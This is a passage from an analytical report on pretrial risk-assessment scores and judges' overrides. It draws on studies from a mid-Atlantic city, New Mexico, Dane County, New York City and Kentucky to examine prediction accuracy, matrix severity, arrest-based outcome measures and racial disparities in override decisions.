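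But if treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, the stronger judges may get some of their results from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions. The comparison can't separate these two skills. A court would value both, but only better prediction would show that a judge was right about whom to release.

The clearest example of a bad reason for harsh overrides is another defendant's arrest. Judges sometimes heard the case of a defendant arrested for a killing or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. The judge hearing the case was usually not the one who had released him, and his arrest gave her almost no information about the next defendants she would see. Yet over the following four shifts, judges' release rates fell by an average of 5.4 points, and harsh overrides rose by 5.2 points. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024),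 a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows the weaker judges' release rates down about 12 points by the second shift. By the fourth shift, release rates were back to normal.

The stronger judges showed no detectable reaction, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Misconduct rates hardly changed after these cases, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit of a few points. Judges' quick return to normal is better evidence that they were overreacting, since a judge who had learned something about risk would have no reason to forget it within days. Fear of blame could also make judges react briefly and then return to normal.

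### A rough verdict on harsh and lenient overrides

Angelova and colleagues assess each judge's overrides as a whole and do not evaluate harsh and lenient ones separately. Their figures allow a rough calculation, but it is this report's own and not a result of the study.

| Recommendation | Decision | Defendants | Observed misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 28,208 | 14.4% |
| Release | Detained (harsh override) | 3,784 | Unknown |
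| Detain | Released (lenient override) | 3,142 | 29.2% |
| Detain | Detained | 2,721 | Unknown |

The study's table rounds the two observed rates to 14% and 29%. The extra decimals here come from the overall rate of 15.9% and the reported 14.8-point gap between the two groups.

If 13.8% of the 31,992 people recommended for release would have committed misconduct, that is about 4,415 people. Those whom judges released account for about 4,065, which leaves about 350 among the 3,784 harsh overrides, or 9%. So the people judges jailed against the recommendation seem to have been safer than those they released in agreement with it, even though the jailed group had nearly twice as many prior arrests.

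The estimated misconduct rate for the harsh overrides has a large margin of error. An error of 0.8 points in the 13.8% average for people recommended for release represents about 256 people. That becomes 6.8 points when all of it falls on the 3,784 harsh overrides, so a 95% range for their rate runs from zero to about 22%. The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted line. A more flexible line puts the average at 12.8%, which would imply a misconduct rate below 1% for the harsh overrides.

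A fair comparison should allow for judges who were simply stricter. If they had made the same number of harsh overrides by lowering the score's cutoff, they would have jailed roughly the people with 17 or 18 points. The earlier table implies a misconduct rate for this group:

- Of every 100 defendants, 84.5 have at most 18 points, and about 11.7 of them would commit misconduct.
- Of the same 100, 74.9 have at most 16 points, and about 9.5 of them would commit misconduct.
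- The 9.6 people in between therefore account for about 2.1 cases of misconduct, a rate of about 22%.

This benchmark is also an estimate, and it would be somewhat lower if a few very strict judges made most of the harsh overrides. Still, 22% is at the top of the plausible range for the people whom judges actually jailed. Taken together, harsh overrides in this city were probably worse at identifying risky people than a lower cutoff would have been. This suggests that judges made errors and were not just being cautious, though it doesn't show that every harsh override was wrong or that every judge made such errors.

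Lenient overrides are harder to assess, even though their outcomes are known. The people released had a 29% misconduct rate, about twice that of people released as recommended, but the score had already rated them as riskier. About seven in ten returned to court without a new arrest. Whether a 29% risk justifies jail depends on the cutoff. A reviewer can't call these releases prediction errors without knowing whether the people jailed as recommended were any riskier.

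The same kind of subtraction gives a misconduct rate of 8.5% for the 2,721 people jailed as recommended. At the estimated average of 14.7%, there would be about 5,565 cases of misconduct among all 37,855 defendants. Subtracting the cases among everyone recommended for release and all the lenient overrides leaves about 230. Judges would then have released the more dangerous people in the high-scoring group and jailed the safer ones, which is hard to believe because the people they jailed had more prior arrests and were much more often on probation or parole. The standard error of the 8.5% rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 points, depending on how the errors in the two estimates are related. The data therefore can't settle whether judges chose well when they made lenient overrides.

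The 2.4-point result from the judge-by-judge comparison is a better measure of error than the 20-point gap between the two kinds of override. That gap compares the 29% risk of people released by lenient overrides with the 9% risk of people jailed by harsh ones. Both figures, like the court's combined override rates, mix judges with different cutoffs, so a gap could appear even if every judge followed the score's ranking. The judge-by-judge comparison avoids this problem.

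The strange 8.5% also affects how much weight to give the comparison with a lottery. Suppose the people jailed as recommended would have had the same 29% misconduct rate as the lenient overrides. The average for all defendants would then be 16.2% instead of 14.7%, a change that sampling error could explain, and the judges' actual rate of 15.9% would be slightly better than the lottery's. The finding that most judges did worse than the score is less affected, because for any judge who released less than 84.5% of defendants, the score's rate depends only on people recommended for release.

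### How much depends on the assumptions

The study assumes that judges have only the aim the city's law allows, which is to release people in order of their risk of misconduct. But the main measure counts a new arrest and a missed hearing equally, and a judge could believe that the arrest is much worse. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with several definitions of misconduct, for different groups of defendants, and with other ways of estimating the missing outcomes.

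| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the score | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its social cost | 91% | 80% |
| Defendants charged with a felony | 78% | 14% |
| Defendants not charged with a felony | 81% | 80% |
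| No adjustment for the shift and time of the hearing | 97% | 41% |
| More flexible line across judges | 98% | 92% |

In every row, most judges did worse than the score, so greater concern about one kind of misconduct than another does not explain the main result. The share who did worse than a lottery ranges from 14% to 92%, making it one of the study's least stable findings.

The study's measure accounts for a judge's use of a single risk cutoff for everybody, but not for cutoffs that vary with the charge. A judge whose cutoffs vary could assess every defendant's risk correctly and still have a higher misconduct rate than the score. This explanation is less likely because most judges still did worse than the score when felonies and other charges were compared separately, though judges may be making finer distinctions within those groups.

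A judge might also have an aim that the law forbids, such as keeping people with jobs out of jail. Her overrides would count as errors in the sense used here, because they serve the law's aims less well than following the score would. But training her to predict misconduct better might not change them.

Without random assignment, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded almost nothing about whether judges did better than the score. Following every recommendation to release would have produced a misconduct rate of 12.7% if none of the people jailed by harsh override would have committed misconduct, and 24.5% if all of them would have. The judges' actual rate, 15.9%, lies between the two. When the researchers applied such extreme assumptions to each judge, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

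They narrowed this range by using the rota. They extended the line only to the release rate of the most lenient judge for each cutoff, rather than to 100%, and made the extreme assumptions only about people whom even that judge would jail. The share of judges worse than the score then lay between 87% and 90%. This is reassuring about the last part of the extrapolation, but the result still relies on the rota giving judges similar cases and on a straight line describing the judges well up to the most lenient judge's release rate.

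### A test that allows judges other aims

The 90% figure is based on the assumption that the judge's aim is the same as the law's. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out what researchers can establish when they don't know a judge's aims or what information she has seen. It provides the theory behind the New York City test described earlier, which found that at least 20% of 25 busy judges made systematic prediction mistakes about missed court dates.

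Researchers can't detect judges' mistakes without assuming something about judges' aims. In the article's 2022 draft, Rambachan proves that any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate predictions if every recorded fact might matter to the judge for its own sake. For example, a judge who jails people with clean records and releases people who have often missed court may be predicting accurately but want people who miss court to go free. Mistakes are also undetectable if researchers assume nothing about what jailed defendants would have done if released, because all of them might have fled.

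A researcher therefore has to set limits on how risky the jailed people could have been, which the New York test did by comparing judges. The researcher also has to name some facts that can matter only as evidence of risk, such as past missed hearings in the New York test.

The New York test is much harder to fail than the comparison in the mid-Atlantic city. A judge who is slightly worse than the score at every release rate is among the 90% in that comparison, but she can still pass the New York test if she never releases a group that is provably riskier than one she jailed. The 20% in New York is a lower limit, so it doesn't contradict the 90%.

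The test also assumes less similarity among judges than the earlier New York simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. According to Rambachan, comparing a model with all judges' decisions at once can reveal mistakes only if the judges share aims and private information. Testing each judge separately avoids that assumption.

The New York mistakes were concentrated among defendants whose predicted risk was very low or very high. Rambachan simulated letting an algorithm make only those decisions, for the judges who had failed the test. To compare the results, Rambachan combined the missed-court rate with the share of people jailed and made pessimistic assumptions about the missing outcomes. Automating only the extreme cases was never worse than leaving them to the judges, and it improved results by up to 20%. Automating all of these judges' decisions had mixed effects, and made results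 up to 25% worse under some ways of weighing missed hearings against detention.

Judges who misjudge extreme cases may therefore still add useful information in the middle of the risk range. A court applying this to overrides would look first at harsh overrides of the lowest scores and lenient overrides of the highest, and would be more hesitant to restrict judges' discretion near the cutoff.

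## Checking whether the recommendation deserved to be followed

A judge who overrides a bad recommendation has not made an error. The comparisons so far have treated the score as the standard, so a reviewer also needs to know how good the score is and whether the local matrix uses it sensibly.

Researchers call the first part of this work validation. *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (Access to Justice Lab, 2025) describes it as comparing people's risk scores with how often they missed court or were arrested after release. In one of the most recent examples, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (2025), Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg validated the PSA on 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. They started with 53,268 cases, but the jail records in most districts were too unreliable to use, so the results cover only two.

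### How well the score ranks people

The usual measure of how well a score ranks people by risk is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen released person who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, with a tie counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

In New Mexico, the AUC was 0.713 for missed court dates, 0.678 for new arrests or charges and 0.584 for the violence flag. The first two figures are typical, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Severson and colleagues follow a convention of calling any AUC above 0.71 good. But if we pair each defendant who had the outcome with each who didn't, a score with an AUC of 0.71 still ranks almost three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

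A reviewer can learn less from a judge's disagreement with a score when the score ranks defendants poorly. A violence flag is weak evidence for a judge to override when releasing someone, and the highest FTA score is somewhat better evidence. The AUC may understate how well a score works, though, because it covers only released people. If judges jail the most dangerous high scorers, the high scorers they release will look more like everyone else.

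### What "high risk" means

"High risk" can mean that a person will probably fail, or only that he is more likely to fail than other people. The table shows, for each kind of misconduct, the share of people in New Mexico who had none.

| Outcome | Lowest category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|
| Attended court (FTA score) | 90.0% | 48.5% |
| No new arrest or charge (NCA score) | 92.0% | 59.6% |
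| No new violent offence (violence flag) | 95.3% | 87.3% |

People with the highest NCA score were five times as likely to be arrested or charged again as people with the lowest, but most people with the highest score were not arrested or charged again. About seven in eight people with a violence flag had no new violent offence. Missing court was the only outcome that occurred for about half of the people in the top risk category.

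These rates probably overstate how well high scorers as a group would do if released, since judges may have released the safer ones. Severson and colleagues meant to exclude people who stayed in jail, but they list only 83% of their sample as released before trial. If the other 17% were counted as successes, the true success rates are lower.

A reviewer should also check calibration, or how closely the stated risk matches the observed rate. Fresno County's leaflet gives success rates of 89% for an FTA score of 1 and 85% for an NCA score of 2. New Mexico's rates were close, at 90.0% and 87.8%. But court attendance was 78.9% in one of the two districts and 65.0% in the other. The second district's average FTA score was about half a point higher, which would explain only about a third of the gap. The AUC was about 0.70 in both. So a score can rank people equally well in two places even though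 the same number corresponds to a different risk in each.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration. A court that has only an AUC doesn't know how often the predicted outcome occurs among defendants with a given score.

### Whether the matrix is harsher than the score warrants

The matrix can be too severe even when the score works well. A reviewer can check this by comparing the observed failure rate for each group that would be detained under the matrix with the level of risk officials meant to accept.

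Dale's invented court recommends detention only above a 40% risk. Suppose it used the PSA, considered only new arrests, and had New Mexico's failure rates. People with an NCA score of 6 would have a 40.4% risk, just above the cutoff, while those with a score of 5 would have a 34% risk. If the court's matrix recommended detention for both groups, it would be harsher than the court's own policy.

Some matrices automatically attach severe recommendations to the violence flag. About 13% of flagged people in New Mexico had a new violent arrest or charge. A rule that detains everyone on the flag alone therefore implies that one such event is at least as bad as eight detentions. Officials might defend that weighting, but they should be aware of it when they adopt the rule.

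When a judge in Dale's court releases a woman with a score of 5, the lenient override departs from the matrix but is consistent with the risk tolerance the matrix is based on. The override is not an error, and the court should correct the matrix.

But a poor recommendation does not make the judge's own reasoning good. If a score barely ranks people by risk in her court, a judge who frees a man because he wore a suit has replaced one weak guess with another. The same checks apply to harsh overrides, where the recommendation is usually better supported. Nine in ten people in New Mexico's lowest risk categories had no misconduct of the kind predicted, so a judge who jails one of them needs a strong reason.

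### The Dane County trial

Validation can't establish whether judges decide better when they see a score, but a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this directly.

For *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) randomised hearings rather than judges. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history if the number was even, and no printout if it was odd. Only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record.

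The judge chose between a signature bond, the county's name for release on recognizance, and cash bail. That choice doesn't determine who is released, since some people pay their bail, and some with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. In the data Imai and colleagues published, 23% of people given cash bail were arrested again anyway, compared with 29% of those given a signature bond. A lenient override in this trial is therefore a signature bond where the recommendation was cash bail, and a harsh override is the reverse.

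Random assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The most detailed analyses use interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single judge heard them.

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of the hearings in which the judge had not seen it. Seeing it raised agreement to 76%. So most of the decisions a court would record as following the recommendation would have happened anyway. When the judge saw the recommendation, the lenient override rate was 48% and the harsh override rate was 11%. Without it, the judge's decisions would have produced rates of 57% and 15%.

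*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final results, which show a similarly modest influence. Among people with an NCA score of 5, judges gave signature bonds to 45% when they had the PSA and 58% when they did not. But 28% of people in the PSA group were arrested again, compared with 27% in the other group. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

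Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the PSA may have ranked people poorly in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly from the lowest FTA scores to the highest. Second, cash bail seems to have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would avoid misconduct because of it, and that the rest would behave the same way with or without it. If so, changing who had to pay could have prevented little misconduct, even with a perfect score.

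### Judge alone, judge with the score, and score alone

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used the interim data to compare the judge's decisions with those the recommendation alone would have produced. They counted two kinds of wrong decision: cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond (needless bail), and a signature bond for someone who is then arrested (a missed risk).

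The trial's design lets researchers measure the change in needless bail, even though nobody can observe needless bail directly. Imai and colleagues' counts, which predate a small update to the data, illustrate the method.

| | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, not arrested again | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
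| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| All hearings | 943 | 948 |

Because the case number decided who was in which group, both groups should contain the same share of people who would avoid arrest on a signature bond. With the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 0.7 percentage points more of these people, so needless bail must have fallen by the same amount. Missed risks fell by 1.1 points, so wrong decisions fell by 1.7 points in total (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

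Chance alone would typically move such a figure by nearly four points, so this is not evidence of an improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method and also found no significant change in wrong decisions. They found no evidence that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at choosing when to override it. But a trial of this size could have missed a benefit or harm of a few points.

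The score never decided a hearing alone, so the third comparison relies on cases where the judge and the recommendation disagreed. Where they agreed, the decision would have been the same either way. In the 943 hearings without the score, the judge ordered a signature bond 195 times when the recommendation was cash bail, and the researchers know what those people did. In another 89 hearings, the judge ordered cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond, and nobody knows what those people would have done if given a signature bond.

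Suppose 130 of the 195 were not arrested again. Following the recommendation would have given those 130 people needless bail, avoided 65 missed risks, and spared the other 89 people cash bail. Even if none of the 89 would have been arrested, the recommendation would have produced at least 41 more needless bails than the judge did. The total number of wrong decisions could have been anywhere from 24 lower to 154 higher than under the judge's decisions, depending on how many of the 89 would have been arrested.

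The real results followed this pattern. Relying on the recommendation alone would have led to substantially more needless bail, with no significant difference in missed risks. The total number of wrong decisions would have been significantly higher only for some groups, including non-white defendants.

Whether the judge or the score alone is better overall depends on how bad one considers each mistake. In the invented example, the judge is certain to be better if a needless bail counts for more than 65 ÷ 41, or about 1.6, missed risks. In the real data, the threshold for new arrests was 1.78. Someone who used that weighting would want cash bail only for people with at least a 64% chance of arrest, because at that point 0.36 × 1.78 equals 0.64. For a court that would impose bail at 40%, the data don't show which is better. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear evidence in favour of the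 score alone at any weighting they tested.

In the 2024 draft of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, the threshold was similar for missed court dates, at 1.63. It was only 0.35 for new violent arrests, because violence is so rare that most bail is unnecessary by that measure.

The score alone was harsher than the judge mainly because of Dane County's matrix, which recommended cash bail for anyone with a 5 or 6 on either scale, and automatically for anyone with a violence flag, certain serious violent charges or an extradition. These rules covered 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed cash bail on 25%. The county could have kept the same scores and chosen a milder matrix, and it has since changed the matrix's form. The result is therefore good evidence that many of the judge's lenient overrides spared people needless bail, but not that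 the judge could rank defendants better than the PSA.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, an older language model, make decisions from the facts the PSA uses. It also imposed more needless bail than the judge. They found cases in which a judge should follow the PSA's recommendation only among people with a violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales, and even there the estimated gain was tiny. The fairly high scores in these cases do fit Rambachan's finding that algorithms are most useful at the extremes of risk.

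### Why the mid-Atlantic city gave the opposite result

The Dane County judge seems to have done at least as well as the recommendation at avoiding needless bail, while Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their score. The two studies compared different things, however. Override rates were similar in both places, so they don't reveal the difference in performance.

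| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Local tool | PSA |
| Decision | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Judges | 62 | 1 |
| Stricter option recommended | 15% of defendants | 36% |
| Stricter option chosen by judges | 17% | 25% |
| Cutoff used for the score | Moved to match each judge's release rate | Fixed by the matrix |

The last row probably matters most. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of differences in cutoff, so their result concerns only how well judges rank people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues left the matrix as it was, so their result combines the score's ranking with the county's choice of cutoff. Even if the score ranked people better than the judge did, following a matrix that severe could still produce more needless bail. Both findings can therefore be true. A fairer test of ranking in Dane County would raise the cutoff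 until the matrix recommended cash bail for 25% of defendants.

Other differences may have contributed. If the PSA did rank people poorly in Dane County, it was easier to match than the city's tool. The trial's one judge may also have been unusually good. That judge could hear from both lawyers, and so may have learned more useful information than judges in the city, who usually decided from a written report before the hearing.

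The city study had twenty times as many hearings as the trial, but it had to extend a trend across judges to estimate what detained people would have done if released. The trial didn't need such a trend, but it could only give a wide range for the results of following the score alone. The city study is stronger evidence about how well judges rank defendants, while the trial is stronger evidence about what happens when a court starts showing judges a score.

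A reviewer in another jurisdiction can start by comparing the share of defendants recommended for detention with the share judges detain. If the first is much larger, as in Dane County, many lenient overrides may reflect only a severe matrix.

### What a new arrest measures

Both studies count a new arrest as misconduct, but arrests depend on the police as well as on the defendant. For example, 20 of every 100 released people might commit an offence in each of two neighbourhoods. If police patrol the first more heavily, they might arrest 10 of the 20 there but only 5 in the second. Arrest records alone would then make released people from the first neighbourhood look twice as dangerous.

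The PSA does not use addresses, but it counts earlier convictions and pending charges, which usually begin with an arrest and so can carry the same imbalance into the score. A validation study may miss this problem because it tests the score against more arrests by the same police. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi criticise such studies for often neglecting how the outcomes they use are produced.

A good override can look like an error when the court's data record arrests rather than crimes. If a judge knows that police in one neighbourhood arrest people for offences they ignore elsewhere, she may release a man from there despite his high score. She could be right about his chance of committing a crime, but his next minor arrest would still be recorded as a failure of her decision.

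Severson and colleagues point out that prosecutors also affect the figures, because their decisions about what to charge and when to dismiss a case change how much misconduct gets recorded and how long a person is at risk of it. The study's measure counts any new arrest or charge, whether for shoplifting or robbery. When the researchers checked the court system's records by hand, their findings matched the records in 99% of cases for missed court dates but in only 92.7% for new arrests and charges.

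A reviewer can repeat the analysis using missed court dates, which depend much less than arrests do on where police patrol. By that measure, most judges in the mid-Atlantic city still did worse than the score, though fewer than when only new arrests counted. Policing may therefore explain some of the judges' apparent errors there, but probably not most.

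## Testing whether overrides differ by race

A judge can predict misconduct better than the score does and still hold Black and white defendants to different standards. She may be more willing to jail Black defendants whom the rules would release (a harsh override), or to free white defendants whom the rules would detain (a lenient one). A reviewer has to test the two kinds separately, because the combined count can be the same for both races even when each kind differs. The table describes an invented court.

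| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for release | 800 | 800 |
| Harsh overrides | 40 (5%) | 120 (15%) |
| Recommended for detention | 200 | 200 |
| Lenient overrides | 120 (60%) | 40 (20%) |
| All overrides | 160 (16%) | 160 (16%) |
| People in jail | 120 | 280 |

Judges in this court override 16% of recommendations for each group, yet they jail more than twice as many Black defendants. Harsh and lenient overrides each account for half of the difference, so a reviewer who looked only at harsh overrides would miss 80 of the 160 extra people in jail.

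### Equal recommendations and unequal decisions in New York City

The simplest test compares how often judges depart from the same recommendation for each racial group. The Data Collaborative for Justice did this with 251,917 New York City arraignments from 2021 to 2023. Before each arraignment, staff of the city's Criminal Justice Agency interviewed the defendant, checked the criminal record and calculated a score from 0 to 25. A higher score means that the person is more likely to attend court. The risk of missing court is the only one that New York law allows judges to act on when they set bail. The tool then gives a recommendation for release on recognizance, a recommendation against it, or a recommendation to consider all options.

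The tool recommended release on recognizance for 87% of Black, 88% of Hispanic and 85% of white defendants. In violent felony cases, the figures were 78%, 78% and 77%. These cases are the most informative because state law permits bail in nearly all of them. The table shows what judges decided in those cases when the tool recommended release on recognizance.

| Judge's decision | Black | Hispanic | White |
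|---|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Supervised release | 30% | 29% | 28% |
| Bail or remand | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Remand means detention without bail. Judges ordered supervised release about equally often for each group, so the racial gap is almost entirely in how often they chose the mildest option rather than the harshest ones.

The size of the gap depends on whether it is expressed in percentage points or in relative terms. The share of defendants given bail or remand is 15 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, while Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* reported that judges set bail for Black people at a rate 51% higher. Both figures are correct. If any decision other than release on recognizance counts as a harsh override, the rates are 74% for Black defendants and 57% for white defendants,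 a difference of 17 points but only 30% in relative terms.

When the tool recommended against release on recognizance, judges granted it anyway in 4% of violent felony cases, 11% of non-violent felony cases and 25% of misdemeanour cases. Data Collaborative for Justice did not break down these lenient overrides by race, so the study's evidence on racial differences covers only harsh overrides.

The study also could not establish whether judges had looked at the recommendation, so some departures may not have been deliberate overrides. This matters less here than it would in a study of why judges distrust the tool, because a judge who never reads the score can still treat people with the same score differently.

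### Counting the same risk factor twice

According to the Data Collaborative for Justice, much of the racial gap arose because judges gave too much weight to facts that the score had already counted. Judges were less likely to follow a recommendation of release on recognizance when the person had a recent warrant, a conviction, a pending case or unstable housing. They followed it roughly half as often for people with no current address as for people who had spent at least three years at their last two addresses.

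A judge can create a racial gap in this way while applying the same rule to everyone. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 Black defendants and 100 white defendants. Forty of the Black defendants and 20 of the white defendants have a recent warrant. The judge sets bail for 60% of people with a warrant and 20% of people without one, regardless of race. She therefore sets bail for 36 Black defendants and 28 white defendants.

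The warrants justify this gap only if they contain information about risk that the score missed. If the score already gives warrants their proper weight, two people with the same score are equally likely to return to court, even if only one of them has a warrant. The judge is then wrong to penalize the warrant again, and her error affects Black defendants more. Even if she never thought about race, this is bias in the sense used here, because she makes harsh overrides more readily for Black defendants at the same risk.

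A researcher who controls for warrants in this example will find no racial gap, because the judge treats people with the same warrant status alike. Controlling for warrants explains how the overall gap arises, but it does not show that the gap is fair.

In the real data, controlling for charge, criminal history, housing, borough and other characteristics reduced the Black–white gap in release on recognizance from 17 points to 9, and the gap in bail from 15 points to 6. Even if the whole reduction came from judges counting facts twice, double-counting would explain only about half of the release gap and three-fifths of the bail gap. Some of the reduction probably came from differences in charges.

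Double counting is also hard to tell apart from a stricter cutoff. A judge who required a higher score than the tool's designers did would turn down more people with warrants, because warrants lower the score. In violent felony cases, judges granted release on recognizance to 39% of people with the maximum score of 25, 29% of those with 23 or 24, and 17% of those with 19 to 22. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare people with and without warrants who have the same score. The study's regressions control for the facts behind the score but not for the score itself.

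Comparing Black and white people with the maximum score would be a cleaner test, because they presumably have no recorded risk factor for a judge to count again. If judges treated the two groups differently, double counting could not be the reason. People with this score make up 52% of everyone whom the tool recommended for release on recognizance. In violent felony cases, judges denied them release on recognizance 61% of the time, for reasons other than double counting. The study reports results by race and by score, but not by race among people with the same score.

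### Whether scores or charges explain New York's gap

Defendants with the same recommendation can have different scores. If a larger share of white than Black defendants had the maximum score of 25, judges with a strict cutoff would release white defendants more often without being biased. Score differences cannot explain the whole gap in New York. White defendants recommended for release were released on recognizance in 43% of violent felony cases. Even if all of them had scored 25, equal treatment at each score would have produced a rate of only 39%, which is the rate for defendants of all races with that score.

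Differences in charges are a more serious possibility. Judges followed the recommendation for 48% of people charged with violent felony assault but only 11% of those charged with a gun offence. Suppose 40% of Black defendants and 15% of white defendants face gun charges, and the rest face assault charges. Judges who ignored race would still release 33% of the Black defendants and 42% of the white ones.

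The 9-point gap remained after controls that included type of charge, but the types were very broad. One combined robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping, because the Criminal Justice Agency had grouped charges to make people in the data harder to identify. Within a group, Black defendants may face graver accusations, or prosecutors may charge them more severely for the same conduct. The Data Collaborative for Justice checked whether the racial gap differed between classes of felony and found no clear pattern, which makes charge severity a somewhat less likely explanation for the gap but doesn't rule it out.

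Prosecutors may have contributed in another way. Older research in the city suggests that their bail requests strongly influence judges. If prosecutors ask for bail more often when the defendant is Black, a judge who defers to them will pass on their bias by setting bail more often for Black defendants. Training only the judge might not solve the problem.

Even if charges explained the entire gap, judges would still need a lawful reason to give them so much weight. In New York, the seriousness of a charge should count only to the extent that it helps predict whether a person will return to court. Among people the tool recommended for release on recognizance, 92% of those released on violent felony charges attended every court date, compared with 90% across all charges. An earlier analysis by the same organisation found that people facing felony weapons charges were more likely than others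 to attend court.

A judge who sets bail because of a gun charge is therefore probably thinking about public safety, which she has no discretion to consider. But the statute is not entirely consistent, because it also tells judges to consider a history of using or possessing guns and whether the alleged offence caused serious harm. In states that allow judges to consider danger, a racial gap that came from gun charges would be much weaker evidence of bias.

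The same test can reveal differences between other groups. With the same controls, women in violent felony cases were 17 percentage points more likely than men to be released on recognizance when the tool recommended it, and 22 percentage points less likely to face bail. This gap is larger than the adjusted gap between Black and white defendants. If men and women with the same recommendation are equally likely to attend court, it also meets the definition of bias used here.

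### Kentucky's gap between counties

Albright found a similar pattern in Kentucky after the state began recommending release without money bail for people with low and moderate risk scores. The recommendation raised the share of white defendants who received this "lenient bail" by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of Black defendants by only 9.4 points. Judges had previously granted it to the two groups at nearly equal rates, about 31% and 30%. Afterwards, Black defendants were less likely to receive it than white defendants with the same score. Albright found no consistent racial gap among people with high scores, for whom there was no recommendation.

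Some difference would have arisen even if judges had followed every recommendation, because a larger share of Black defendants had high scores. Albright calculates that 94.8% of white and 91.5% of Black defendants would then have received lenient bail, a gap of 3.3 points. The actual rates were 46% and 36.7%, a gap of 9.3 points. Harsh overrides therefore widened the gap, but full compliance would not have returned it to its earlier size.

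Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating Black defendants worse than white ones. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges in places with more Black defendants had changed their habits less, for defendants of both races.

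Suppose two counties each have 1,000 people whom the rules recommend for release. The first county has 50 Black defendants and 950 white ones, and its judge releases 60% of each group. The second has 300 Black defendants and 700 white ones, and its judge releases 30% of each group. Across the two counties, the judges release 47% of white defendants but only 34% of Black defendants, even though each judge releases both groups at the same rate.

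Across Kentucky, a Black defendant was less likely to benefit from the recommendation than a white defendant with the same score. This disparity gives a state official reason to worry, but it isn't enough to show that either judge's overrides are biased.

Comparisons within each judge's caseload can also miss bias that affects all of a judge's defendants. A judge who associates her county's Black population with crime might be harsh towards everyone, including white defendants, and so pass the test. Albright found that judges responded about 4 points less to the recommendation for every 10-point increase in the share of their defendants who were Black. One suggested reason is that recommendations protect judges from blame less well in racially mixed places, but judges there may also differ in experience, in how competitive their elections are, or in their past exposure to misconduct. These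 results on race come from the March 2024 version of the paper, and the April 2025 version has no section on them.

### Why gaps shrink when judges follow recommendations

In the RAND study, Anwar and colleagues found smaller racial disparities in detention among judges who followed the tool more often. Judges who followed it less often gave extra weight to long criminal histories and serious charges. If these are more common among Black defendants, that extra weight would create a racial gap, as the warrants did in the earlier example.

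The result fits the idea that harsh overrides are a source of disparity, but part of it follows arithmetically from how often judges override. Suppose one judge overrides recommendations to release for 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants, while another does so for 10% and 5%. Both are twice as likely to override the recommendation when the defendant is Black, but the first judge's gap is 20 percentage points and the second's is 5, because the second overrides less often. The second judge's smaller gap does not show that she is fairer when she overrides, although her overrides harm a smaller share of Black defendants.

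A judge who followed every recommendation would reproduce any racial difference in the recommendations. In New York, that difference would be almost zero. In a court whose score or matrix recommended detention for many more Black defendants, following it more closely could widen the gap.

### The outcome test

All of these comparisons assume that people with the same score are equally risky. The outcome test avoids that assumption by comparing misconduct among the people released. If a judge applies one cutoff to everyone, the riskiest people she is willing to release, called marginal defendants, should have the same misconduct rate in each racial group. If marginal white defendants have a higher rate than marginal Black defendants, the judge has accepted greater risks for white people.

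Using averages for everyone released can give the opposite answer. The next table describes an invented judge who predicts risk perfectly and releases white defendants with a risk of up to 30% but Black defendants only with a risk of up to 20%. Each group has 1,000 people.

| Risk of misconduct | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700, all released | 300, all released |
| 20% | 100, all released | 500, all released |
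| 30% | 100, all released | 100, all detained |
| 40% | 100, all detained | 100, all detained |
| **Average misconduct among those released** | **13.3%** | **16.3%** |
| **Misconduct among marginal releases** | **30%** | **20%** |

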